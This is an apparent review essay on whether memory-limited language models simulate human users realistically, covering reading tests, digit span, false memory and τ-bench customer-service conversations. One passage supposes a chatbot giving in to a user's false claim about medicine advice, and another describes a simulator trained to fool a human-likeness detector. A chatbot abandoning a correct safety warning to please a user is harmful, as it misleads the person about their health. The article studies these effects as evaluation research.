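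The models answered the same questions. For each pair of texts, Wang and colleagues checked whether the model scored higher on the same text as people did. The best simulator, Llama 3 8B with the Compactor, agreed with people on about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the Compactor, the same model agreed with them on about 47 percent. Leading models without a memory limit predicted that readers would answer every question correctly, whichever text they read, so their predictions can't help a tutor choose between texts.

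The Compactor's benefit wasn't consistent across models, and the best result out of so many combinations of model and method is likely to be partly luck. The human ranking is also noisy. With 100 people and 40 texts, only two or three people read each text on average, so one careless reader could reverse the order of two texts. Nobody can be expected to match such a ranking perfectly. Judging the 65 percent would require the human ceiling, meaning how often a second group of readers would agree with the first, and Wang and colleagues don't give it.

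### Norwegian schoolchildren

Balog and Bakken had far more human data. They used 71,789 answers from 2,359 pupils in grades 4 to 6, covering 750 questions about 156 texts. They split the pupils into two halves by class, using one half to evaluate the simulators and the other to show how much two groups of real pupils differ. The evaluation half answered 68.7 percent of questions correctly and the other half 66.1 percent. Each simulated pupil answered the same questions as one real pupil from the evaluation half.

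Six models prompted to act like a fifth-grader averaged between 95.6 and 98.5 percent. Balog and Bakken tried the prompt in Norwegian on two models, and the scores barely changed.

They also compared the spread of pupils' scores, P, with the spread of simulated scores, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is the average of the two distributions, and KL measures how far each distribution is from M. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and rises as they overlap less. It was 0.006 between the two halves of real pupils. The gap in the table is the difference from pupils' average score in percentage points.

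| Model | Gap: prompt | Gap: question-guided | Gap: single-pass | Divergence: prompt | Divergence: question-guided | Divergence: single-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 23.8 | 3.1 | 0.713 | 0.470 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 23.8 | 3.7 | 0.679 | 0.475 | 0.093 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 28.1 | 9.1 | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.120 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 22.6 | 9.6 | 0.646 | 0.418 | 0.122 |
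| Mixtral 8x22B | 26.9 | 23.7 | 12.4 | 0.634 | 0.467 | 0.170 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 0.732 | 0.618 | 0.188 |

The single-pass limit removed most of the gap for every model except Mixtral and GPT-5.4, for which it removed a little over half. The lowest divergence, 0.086, is still about 14 times the divergence between the two groups of real pupils. The question-guided version made much less difference, as expected if it hardly limits memory. With this version, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash were still further from pupils' spread of scores than random guessing, which has a divergence of 0.518.

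Of the 750 questions, 668 require pupils to find information in one part of a text. On these, the single-pass versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored within about 2 points of pupils. On the other 82, which require pupils to connect information or reflect on the text, the gaps were 17 points for Llama and 10 for Gemini. The overall average therefore mainly reflects how well the limit works for finding information.

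Balog and Bakken also varied the memory capacity, running each setting once on the same two models. They tried 2 to 12 facts for the single-pass version and 1 to 5 for the question-guided one. Single-pass scores were closest to pupils' scores at small capacities and moved away as capacity increased. A capacity of four facts gave the best match or close to it. The question-guided version came closest with one fact.

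A value of C chosen in advance worked well, which is encouraging, but the best value probably depends on the test as well as on children's memory. The texts have about five questions each, and the model is prompted to list the facts most relevant to the questions it will get. Four well-chosen facts can cover a good share of five questions, but they would cover a smaller share of twenty. With twenty questions per text, the simulated pupil's score would therefore fall, although a real pupil would remember just as much.

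A process unrelated to memory can also produce a similar score. Balog and Bakken took the prompted models' answers and randomly changed correct ones to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. They write that this doesn't reproduce the pupils' score distributions, but by their own measure it came almost as close as the single-pass version: 0.102 against 0.093 for Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.093 against 0.086 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Telling forgetting from random error requires checking which questions the simulated pupils get wrong.

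Balog and Bakken conclude that the results support restricting how much information a simulator can use, but don't establish that CBUS reads and remembers as a child does. A child may keep an irrelevant detail or misremember an important one, whereas CBUS uses a capable model to pick out the important facts and record them accurately.

### Why smaller models often come closer

Leong and colleagues tested both mechanisms on 27 models, including some from the second half of 2026. For comparison, 201 adults listened once to short passages about invented things, such as a fruit called the Mirelon, and then answered questions about them. They got 46.7 percent exactly right. Models given only a prompt were more accurate than people. With each kind of memory limit, at least some combinations of model and settings matched people's average. This is weaker evidence than a match with settings chosen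 in advance, because when many combinations are tried, some are likely to score near 47 percent.

Large models tended to remain too accurate even with a memory limit. Among the Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), accuracy rose with size. In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also gained less from the Compactor than most of the smaller models. Size doesn't fully explain the results, though, because in Balog and Bakken's test, Llama 3.3 70B came much closer to pupils than GPT-4o mini did, and Gemini 3.7 Flash came slightly closer.

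One likely reason is that a more capable model writes better notes. It can fit more into each one, as the digit results show, and may be better at predicting what a test will ask. It can also do more with the notes afterwards. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that CBUS can still use general knowledge of language and eliminate unlikely answers. A strong model with no note about the underwear question might still infer the answer from what it knows about colours and love.

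Weak models may also get human-like scores for the wrong reasons. Llama 3 8B repeated 20 digits without the Compactor and none with it, so it probably had trouble using the notes. A milder version of this problem could lower a model's score to the human average without making its memory more like a human's.

Four notes therefore don't limit memory equally in every model. If a developer moves a simulated customer to a newer model and keeps the four notes, the customer may start to remember more, and the support agent under test will then seem to explain things better than before. The developer could compensate with fewer or shorter notes, but would need data from real customers to know how much to cut.

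## Do memory-limited models make the same mistakes as people?

A simulated user with four notes can match people's average score and still fail on different questions. Suppose people and a simulator answer the same five questions about a tutor's explanation:

| Question | People correct | Simulator correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 40% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 90% |
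| Average | 60% | 60% |

The averages are the same, but the simulator struggles with the questions people find easy and does well on the ones they find hard. Item agreement measures this. It is the correlation between people's success rates h and the simulator's success rates s:

item agreement = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here h̄ and s̄ are the two averages. A value of 1 means the two sets of rates rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relation. In the example, item agreement is −0.91.

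Suppose the tutor has time to repeat two of the five facts, and repeating a fact makes everyone remember it. A tutor tuned on the simulator would repeat the facts behind questions 1 and 2. This would raise the simulator's average to 88 percent but people's only to 66 percent. Repeating the facts behind questions 4 and 5 would raise people's average to 88 percent.

Item agreement does not measure whether a simulator's average score is right. A simulator that scores 10 points too high on every question still has a perfect item agreement of 1, so a developer also needs to check the average.

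### Invented fruits and fabrics

Leong and colleagues compared simulators with people on averages, reactions to changes in a text, and agreement on individual items. Each of the 201 listeners heard four passages, one each about an invented astronomical object, fabric, fruit and martial art.

Each passage had five facts and came in four versions. One stated each fact once and added filler. Two others restated each fact in different words, once in one version and twice in the other. The last stated each fact once and then described something similar. For example, after hearing about a fruit called the Mirelon, people heard about another fruit, the Quessaro, with its own colour, pigment and botanical name.

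Listeners answered five questions per passage. Each question listed four statements and "None of the above", and an answer counted as correct only if the listener selected exactly the true statements. Restating each fact once raised people's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, and adding the similar thing lowered it by 5.2 points.

Leong and colleagues found the human ceiling by splitting the listeners into two random halves 2,000 times and comparing which questions each half found hard. The median correlation was 0.94, so people largely agree about which questions are hard.

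They tested their 27 models with ordinary prompts, the Compactor, CBUS and a 60-word summary. They also tried a version of CBUS that forgets at random. The model lists 12 facts, and the program randomly selects four to keep.

Changing the version of a passage hardly affected models with only a prompt. Models with a memory limit generally reacted more strongly to the second fruit than people did. A likely reason is that facts about the Quessaro take up notes, so a model that divides four notes equally between the fruits keeps only two facts about the Mirelon. Even so, some combinations of model and settings matched people's average and the size of both effects, especially with random forgetting.

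A lottery can make restatement helpful without any model of human memory. A fact that appears once in the list of 12 has a 33 percent chance of being among the four items that survive. If it appears twice, in different words, the chance that at least one copy survives is 58 percent. A simulator can therefore benefit from repetition as much as people do, even though it forgets for a different reason.

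No simulator came near the human ceiling for item agreement. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Prompt only | Compactor | 60-word summary | CBUS | CBUS, random forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
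| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.07 | −0.17 |

The Compactor lowered item agreement for at least 21 of the 27 models. With only a prompt, GPT-6 Sol makes few mistakes, but to some extent it makes them on questions that people also find hard. With four notes, it makes many more mistakes, and these depend mainly on which facts it happened to write down. A developer who added the notes to bring the simulator's score closer to people's would make it worse at predicting which facts people need to hear again.

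Item agreement was highest among models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3 4B, reached 0.40 with the Compactor and 0.58 with random forgetting. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports a similar result for school mathematics, where models with weaker mathematical abilities were often better at simulating struggling students. But a small model may also be worse at holding a conversation, which neither study tested.

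### Forgetting and misremembering

Leong and colleagues summarise the difference between the two kinds of error as "models forget; humans misremember." People also forgot things, often missing true statements, but in 28.7 percent of their answers they selected at least one false statement. Hearing about the second fruit raised the share of false statements they accepted from 10.9 to 14.4 percent.

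Except for the smallest, the models rarely accepted false statements. Instead, they left out true ones or chose "None of the above" when one of the statements was true. When the passage included a second fruit, the typical model missed more true statements but accepted no more false ones.

This helps to explain the low item agreement. Imagine a pure forgetter that remembers each fact with probability q, independently of the others, and never accepts a false statement. If it remembers nothing relevant, it answers "None of the above". A question with two true statements requires two facts, so it gets that question right with probability q². With q = 0.556, its average is the same as people's:

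| True statements in the question | Number of questions | People correct | Pure forgetter correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 67% | 56% |
| 2 | 11 | 42% | 31% |
| 3 | 1 | 26% | 17% |
| Average | | 47% | 47% |

The pure forgetter is always right when no statement is true, whereas people usually pick a false one. If we use people's average for each type of question, the forgetter's item agreement is only about 0.08. Several of the leading models scored close to this with a memory limit, although real models are more complicated. Changing how many facts the forgetter remembers would not remove this mismatch with people, because it would still get the three questions with no true statement right.

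The difference between forgetting and misremembering matters when a test depends on what the user believes. Suppose a chatbot tells someone not to take two medicines together. A user who forgets this may ask again, and a good chatbot will repeat the warning. A user who misremembers may write, "You said I could take both," which tests whether the chatbot corrects the user or gives in to please them. A simulated user that only forgets would rarely make such a false claim by itself, so the test could miss a dangerous kind of sycophancy.

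### How much can 20 questions show?

The experiment had only 20 questions, so the item agreement of any one model is uncertain. For a correlation of 0.39, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.71. The results are too imprecise to rank the models or to establish how much the Compactor harmed GPT-6 Sol. The gap between models and people is more certain, because even for Qwen3 4B's 0.58, the interval ends at about 0.81, well below the human figure of 0.94. The fall in item agreement across so many models is also informative, but they all answered the same questions, so an unusual set could have affected them all.

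People listened to the passages, while the models read transcripts. Leong and colleagues chose audio to stop people from rehearsing the text, but it may have made unfamiliar names harder to recognise. For example, one question asks whether the Mirelon's pigment is "nivellin" or "thornellin", and someone who didn't hear the name clearly might choose the wrong one without having misremembered anything. Mishearing is a less convincing explanation for the extra false answers people gave after hearing about a second fruit, because the version without that fruit included the same description of the Mirelon.

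The test may also underestimate how often people confuse similar things. Leong and colleagues avoided false statements that used details from the passages, so listeners had no chance to attribute the Quessaro's pigment to the Mirelon. However, at least one false statement, that the fruit continues to ripen after harvest, does fit the Quessaro. A real customer comparing two phone contracts could easily attribute one contract's fee to the other.

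The benefit of restatement is also hard to interpret. The version that stated each fact once had filler where the other had restatements, so people may have remembered more from the version with restatements partly because it had less irrelevant material.

The listeners were adults in the United States, and they answered every question immediately after hearing a passage of about a minute. Leong and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to longer delays or to conversation, the conditions in which simulated users need to remember things.

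### Norwegian pupils and a random guesser

Balog and Bakken compared item difficulty on 750 questions, which makes their correlations much more precise. Item agreement between two halves of their real pupils was 0.895. The single-pass version of CBUS, which lists four facts before it sees any question, scored between 0.22 and 0.38 depending on the model. A program that answered at random scored higher, at 0.409.

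The random guesser predicts some of the pupils' difficulties because question format affects both its score and theirs. It gets half of the true-or-false questions right, fewer of the multiple-choice ones, and very few of those that require ticking every correct box, which pupils also find much harder. By rank correlation, which compares only the order of the questions by difficulty, two of the six single-pass simulators did beat the guesser's 0.319, and the better one reached 0.370. Real pupils reached 0.845.

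Researchers measuring the effect of memory would do better to calculate item agreement separately for each type of question. Otherwise, errors caused by the tick-box format can raise a simulator's agreement score.

The question-guided version of CBUS, which makes a new list of facts for each question, had higher item agreement than the single-pass version with every model. Its agreement ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 overall. On questions that require pupils to connect information or reflect on the text, agreement reached 0.56 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.59 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but the version's average scores were far too high. A developer choosing between the two versions would have to decide whether it matters more to match pupils' average scores or their mistakes on particular questions.

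The same conflict appears when the capacity changes. In the single-pass version, small capacities gave the most realistic scores, but item agreement stayed level or improved as capacity increased. Tuning the memory limit to match the average human score can therefore make the model worse at predicting which questions people get wrong.

Balog and Bakken used two controls to find out what the memory limit contributes. One, answer-noising, randomly turns correct answers into wrong ones.

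| Simulator | Llama: item agreement | Llama: rank correlation | Gemini Flash-Lite: item agreement | Gemini Flash-Lite: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.241 | 0.179 | 0.290 | 0.220 |
| Answer-noising | 0.216 | 0.065 | 0.266 | 0.090 |
| Single-pass, four chosen facts | 0.301 | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.295 |
| Single-pass, four random facts | 0.304 | 0.266 | 0.316 | 0.260 |

Answer-noising almost eliminates the rank correlation. The prompted models answer most questions correctly every time, so after the random changes, the error rates on these questions differ mainly by chance. The few questions that the models usually fail still stand out, which is probably why the ordinary correlation falls less. The memory limit does better on both measures, so it contributes something that random errors don't.

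An instruction can do this too, at least for one model. When prompted to play a below-average pupil, Gemini Flash-Lite had an item agreement of 0.340 and a rank correlation of 0.320, both higher than with the memory limit.

The other control keeps four facts at random from a list of 12, the same kind of forgetting that Leong and colleagues used. This worked about as well as letting the model choose the facts. Balog and Bakken conclude that the number of facts matters far more than which ones the model selects.

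The model had already picked the 12 facts as important, so the control doesn't show that four facts drawn from the whole text, including trivial details, would work equally well.

People don't forget at random. They agree closely about which questions are hard, so something about the facts, the wording or what people already know must make some answers easier to get right. If choosing at random what a simulated user remembers works as well as letting the model choose, the model's choice captures little of this pattern, which weakens the case that these simulators reproduce human memory. The simulators limit how much a user remembers, but they still need a realistic account of what the user remembers.

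Balog and Bakken make the narrower claim that restricting information improves the match with pupils on both scores and item difficulty. On item difficulty, the single-pass version matched pupils better than the prompt did with four of the six models, and slightly worse with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

There are similar reasons for caution in research on exam questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which prompts lowered a model's scores but didn't reliably reproduce learners' errors. According to *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), a less accurate model may still choose different wrong answers than people do. This difference matters because a student's wrong answer can show a tutor what the student has misunderstood.

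### Missing digits and wrong digits

Wang and colleagues also looked at mistakes in the digit-span task. A model that remembers seven digits has a human-like score, but its mistakes on longer series may still look nothing like a person's.

Models given only a reminder of human memory limits often repeated the whole series with one or two digits changed in the middle. Of their wrong answers, 87 percent had the right number of digits, compared with 55 percent for people. With the Compactor, models often gave the beginning correctly and then stopped, for example answering 31034 when the series was 31034131.

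Wang and colleagues also calculated how often a wrong digit followed another wrong digit:

| | Chance that the next digit is also wrong |
|---|---|
| People | 71.2% |
| Prompt with a memory reminder | 56.1% |
| Compactor | 94.1% |

The prompted models' errors are too isolated, while the Compactor's come in long runs, as expected if it loses the end of the series. Even this measure could mislead a developer who tuned a simulator to match the human figure. A simulator that took about 60 percent of its wrong digits from the prompted models and 40 percent from the Compactor would come very close to that figure without making either kind of mistake the way people do.

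If a support agent asked customers to read back a reference number and checked only its length, the check would catch every number that the Compactor cut short. It would catch 45 percent of people's wrong answers and only 13 percent of the prompted models'. A developer testing with the Compactor would therefore greatly overestimate how well the check works. Wang and colleagues describe the Compactor as a first step and say that human-like patterns of forgetting need more work.

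### Could a simulated user misremember?

In a standard test of false memory, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and later often believe that "sleep" was on it. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that the larger language models it tested were not susceptible to this effect, whereas people in the study it uses for comparison falsely recognised such missing words 70 percent of the time. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) found a weak version of the effect in a model that accepted 11.4 percent of missing words like "sleep" and 5.3 percent of other words that weren't on the list.

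Written notes seem to prevent this kind of error. *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a size-limited text memory, which the model rewrote after each of ten simulated days of conversation. In the word-list test that followed, the model never claimed to have seen the missing word. Zou's explanation is that the model can't read back a word it never wrote down. The Compactor and CBUS also rely on written notes, so they will probably also fail to reproduce this human error.

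False memories can get into such notes if the conversation is altered before each nightly rewrite. When Zou made plausible changes, such as replacing "peaches" with "cherries", the model stored them as facts. With 40 percent of messages altered, its recall fell from 76 to 60 percent. When a question had one altered message and another that still gave the right answer, the model answered correctly only 40 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent when nothing was altered. Passages from *Moby-Dick* had no such effect, because the model recognised that they didn't belong and left them out.

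A developer could use this method to make a simulated user misremember, by altering a few details before the model takes notes. But the developer would have to decide which details to alter and how. Choosing them at random would have the same problem as random forgetting, because the simulated user wouldn't necessarily misremember the same things people do.

Another approach is to build a memory that confuses similar items. An embedding represents a word as a point in a space where words with related meanings are close together. In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), a program stores the points for the studied words and accepts a new word as studied if its point is close enough to them. With the threshold set so that it never accepts unrelated words, the program accepted an average of 58.3 percent of the missing words across 24 lists, compared with about 55 percent for people. To be useful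 as a simulator, it should also make this error most often on the lists where people do.

Giving a simulated user such a memory may not be enough to make it err as people do. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports the same 58.3 percent rate of false memories for a database of embeddings, but none for language models that reasoned explicitly about the list. It suggests that people differ from these models because they have no external record to check, and because checking where a memory came from takes effort. If a simulated user could look up the original words, it could correct the errors its memory was supposed to produce.

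The memory limit itself can also cause distortion. D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues (2025), in *GENESIS*, trained a model to compress pictures of coloured digits and then rebuild them from memory. With plenty of capacity, the model reproduced the details of each handwritten digit, but with little capacity it filled in missing details with what was typical, so different versions of the same digit came out looking alike. Unlike the Compactor, which deletes whole facts, this kind of memory keeps something about every picture but makes it less accurate.

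*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) applies a similar idea to stories. Its program compresses a story into a gist, a list of numbers that represents the story's general meaning, and can also store the phrases that are hardest to predict from the gist. To recall the story, a language model rebuilds it from the gist and any stored phrases.

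One story is about Jane, who oversleeps on her first day at a new job and arrives an hour late. The version rebuilt from the gist alone added that she got lost on the way to the office, which is a common reason for being late. A simulated customer with this kind of memory might hear that refunds are available for 14 days and later insist that the agent had said 30, because 30 is more common.

Some of the model's errors resemble people's. In an earlier experiment, people watched videos that stopped too early or continued past a natural ending. When they recalled the videos, they tended to add an ending to those that stopped early and leave out the extra material from those that ran on. Spens and Burgess found the same tendencies when their model recalled stories that they had cut short or extended. This is better evidence than a matching average, because the kind of mistake depends on where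 the material ends for both the model and people. Spens and Burgess didn't test whether the same questions are difficult for both.

A memory-limited model's mistakes also depend on what it has learned. Spens and Burgess trained copies of a model on different kinds of Wikipedia article and then on the same folk tale. The copy trained on sport recalled the men in the tale playing football, and the one trained on health added a doctor who bandaged a wound. To misremember like a ten-year-old, a simulated pupil would need a ten-year-old's expectations, but language models learn mostly from text written by adults.

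## Which differences between real and simulated users in conversation can limits explain?

Unlike a pupil taking a reading test, who only has to answer the questions, a customer talking to a support agent also decides how much to write, when to mention a detail, whether to object and when to give up. Simulated customers make these decisions differently from real ones. Limits on memory, attention or precision can correct the differences that come from remembering, noticing or calculating too well, but people's decisions also depend on their feelings, habits and personal reasons.

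### 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares people and simulators on τ-bench, the customer-service test with airline and retail tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and gave 31 language models the same roles. The people and the models all talked to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

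The comparison covers four kinds of behaviour:

- Communication style includes the length of messages, politeness, and habits such as using dashes or replying with only "ok".
- Information pattern is how much customers write at the start and how many details, such as order numbers, they put in each message.
- Clarification includes asking questions and sounding unsure or certain.
- Error reaction includes emotional or accusing language and changes of approach, such as suggesting an alternative.

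If S is the simulator's figure on some measure and H is people's, the similarity is:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(S, H) / (S + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. Only 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 percent of people's, which gives a similarity of 7. The formula ignores which rate is higher, so a simulator that hedges twice as often as people gets the same score as one that hedges half as often.

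The User-Sim Index averages scores for the four kinds of behaviour with two others: how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match those with people on easier and harder tasks. Comparing one group of people with another gives a score of 92.7, the human ceiling. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8B |
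|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 44.1 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 67.1 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 48.9 | 56.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 45.3 | 80.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 67.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 86.0 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 61.7 | 62.0 |

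About two thirds of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people comes from communication style and ratings. Information pattern, where missing limits seem most likely to matter, accounts for only 11 percent. Some of the style gap is unrelated to how people think. For example, in a smaller test on 50 tasks, 59 percent of GPT-5-mini's messages contained a dash, compared with 1.7 percent of people's.

The people in this study were playing assigned roles with no money of their own at stake, so real customers might complain more. GPT-5 also screened their conversations and removed those in which it judged that the participant hadn't made a reasonable effort to follow the instructions. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The remaining participants were probably more attentive than a company's usual customers.

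### Limits, motives and habits

Zhou and colleagues measured how real and simulated users differ but not why, so sorting the differences by cause is a matter of interpretation. People may leave out information because they have forgotten it, never knew it or don't want to type it. Simulators that give all their information at once and are rarely unsure may therefore lack limits on memory, knowledge or effort. Politeness, a uniform style and failing to complain about errors look more like signs of missing motives, emotions and social habits. A simulator that forgets part of the agent's message could still be too polite.

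This sorting can be tested. If a missing limit causes a difference, adding the limit should reduce it. If simulators err in opposite directions in different settings, the lack of one limit is unlikely to explain both errors. If a model without any added limit already behaves like people, simulating that behaviour doesn't require one, even if a limit causes it in people.

### Giving everything at once

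In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if the customer has it, the order number. The real person types only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answers in full sentences and explains that it doesn't remember the order number. The person takes eight messages to finish and GPT-4o takes three.

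Other comparisons found similar differences. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations in which people planned trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a skill with 1,856 in which language models simulated the users. People's messages averaged 37 tokens (words or parts of words), and the simulators' averaged 178. People usually worked out a plan step by step, while simulators more often asked for the whole plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

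Examples of human messages may not be enough to make simulated users write like people. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), simulated participants in a task with a game board were given 14 messages written by people as part of their instructions. The simulated participants still mentioned specific board positions more often than people did, and less often wrote messages that did only one thing.

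Forgetting can't explain much of the difference on τ-bench. People had their instructions on the screen beside the chat, and the simulators had theirs in the prompt, so neither group had to remember details like an order number. The people still gave their information gradually.

Effort is a better explanation. Suppose looking up and typing an order number takes 3 points of effort, and supplying it later adds 1 point for the delay. If the agent needs the number half the time, waiting to be asked takes 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 2 points on average, which is less than the 3 points for giving it straight away, so a customer should wait. If the agent always needs it, waiting takes 4 points, so the customer should give it straight away. A simulator for which typing takes no effort should give it straight away in both cases.

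This limit is a penalty on writing. Limiting memory to four notes wouldn't have the same effect, because the simulated customer could put its name, postcode and order number in one note and send all three in its first message.

Simulated users may also talk so much when they could act instead because talking takes them no effort. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests AI systems with simulated users in interactive worlds, people spoke 0.39 times per 100 time steps and simulated users 16.10 times. The human rate covers the whole session, while the simulated rate excludes periods when scheduled events controlled the user's actions. Simulated users spoke far more often by either measure.

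In ordinary chatbot use, the difference may also arise because people discover what they want as they go. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, took conversations from WildChat, a large collection of people's chats with AI systems. They used language models to extract the goal of each conversation, gave the goal to a simulator, and recorded how quickly it revealed the parts of the goal. Real users revealed 56 percent of the parts in their first message, while prompted models revealed 70 to 77 percent.

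But the simulator received a goal extracted from the finished conversation. Someone who asks for a cover letter may think of making it shorter only after seeing the first draft, while the simulator's goal may include that request from the start. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the τ-bench and planning studies also had their tasks in advance.

### Models trained to write as users

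Simulators can learn to reveal information gradually without any added limit. Developers train a model on records of people talking to chatbots, so that it writes the person's messages instead of the assistant's. Gul and colleagues found that two models trained this way didn't put too much in their first message, but they often left things out altogether. By the end of the conversation, UserLM-8B had covered only 68 percent of its goal on average, and the newer model 80 percent.

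Zhou and colleagues tested four models specially trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour, and all did poorly, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2 on the User-Sim Index. UserLM-8B gave nearly twice as many identifiers per message as people did and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, although in Gul and colleagues' tests it revealed its goals gradually. Zhou and colleagues attribute the specialised models' low success rates to trouble following complex role instructions, not to realistic behaviour. Customer service was also outside UserLM-8B's training, which used chatbot conversations.

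Gul and colleagues improved on this approach with UserLM-2.0. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on people's messages, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for covering its goal, ending the conversation at the right time and sounding human. They scored how human it sounded with a detector trained to tell its messages from real ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps, because otherwise the simulator learned a narrow style that the detector classified as human.

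UserLM-2.0 covered 88 percent of its goals, revealed them at close to the human pace and repeated itself about as much as people do. Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it covers at least 80 percent of the goal, ends properly, passes some basic checks and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. By this measure, 46.2 percent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1 percent for the best earlier simulator, 6.7 percent for a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2 percent for real conversations.

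Fooling one detector out of three is a fairly low standard. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 gave that model's conversations a 9 percent average probability of being real, compared with 25 percent for the same model before reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning made the model easier to recognise in at least one respect. Gul and colleagues tested UserLM-2.0 only in chats with one assistant, so it is unclear how it would do in customer service.

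These models are like the chess networks that predict people's moves without looking ahead. They can reproduce the effects of effort, forgetting or uncertain wishes without having any of them. This is enough for a developer who needs a realistic pace in familiar conversations. There is less reason to expect the models to respond realistically to a new kind of agent, such as one that sends messages ten times as long.

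### Sounding unsure and knowing too much

Some simulators express uncertainty more often than people do. GPT-4o used words such as "maybe" or "I think" in 14.6 percent of its messages, twice as often as people (7.3 percent), while UserLM-8B used them in only 3.0 percent. A person who wanted to exchange a luggage set asked once whether it was possible. GPT-4o's version of the same customer wondered whether it was cursed with bad luck and wrote that it was crossing its fingers.

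Counting uncertain words doesn't measure uncertainty, because a simulator can sound doubtful without lacking any information, and a person who lacks information may not mention it. Wang, Geng and colleagues found a better sign that simulators lack human limits on knowledge. People asked more specific questions than simulators about trips, meals and gifts, but less specific ones about learning a new skill. The researchers suggest that people knew too little about the skill to ask anything precise, a difficulty the language models didn't have.

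Too much knowledge can also change how a simulated user reacts to an AI system. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Simulators wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether the simulated user disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on their own view. The assistant's position was also judged correct or incorrect.

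| Assistant's reply | Real users who push back | GPT-6 Luna pushes back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user, correctly | 19% | 21% |
| Challenges the user, incorrectly | 24% | 49% |
| Endorses the user's view, correctly | 7% | 16% |
| Endorses the user's view, incorrectly | 12% | 58% |

Real users pushed back mainly when the assistant disagreed with them, whereas GPT-6 Luna pushed back mainly when the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant agreed with the user Luna was playing. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. When the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees anything fall in, the real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why the argument fails.

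A sycophancy test with this simulator would pressure the assistant mostly when the assistant was wrong, so it would provide little evidence about whether the assistant sticks to a correct answer when a mistaken user objects.

Deleting parts of the conversation wouldn't solve this problem, because Luna's knowledge of physics comes from its training. Huang instructed Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Luna then disputed 41 percent of mistaken endorsements instead of 57 percent, but disputed mistaken challenges about as often as before (52 percent instead of 54). Huang points out that if too much knowledge were the only cause, the instruction should have reduced both. Luna may also lack a person's attachment to a view, which is a motive rather than a limit.

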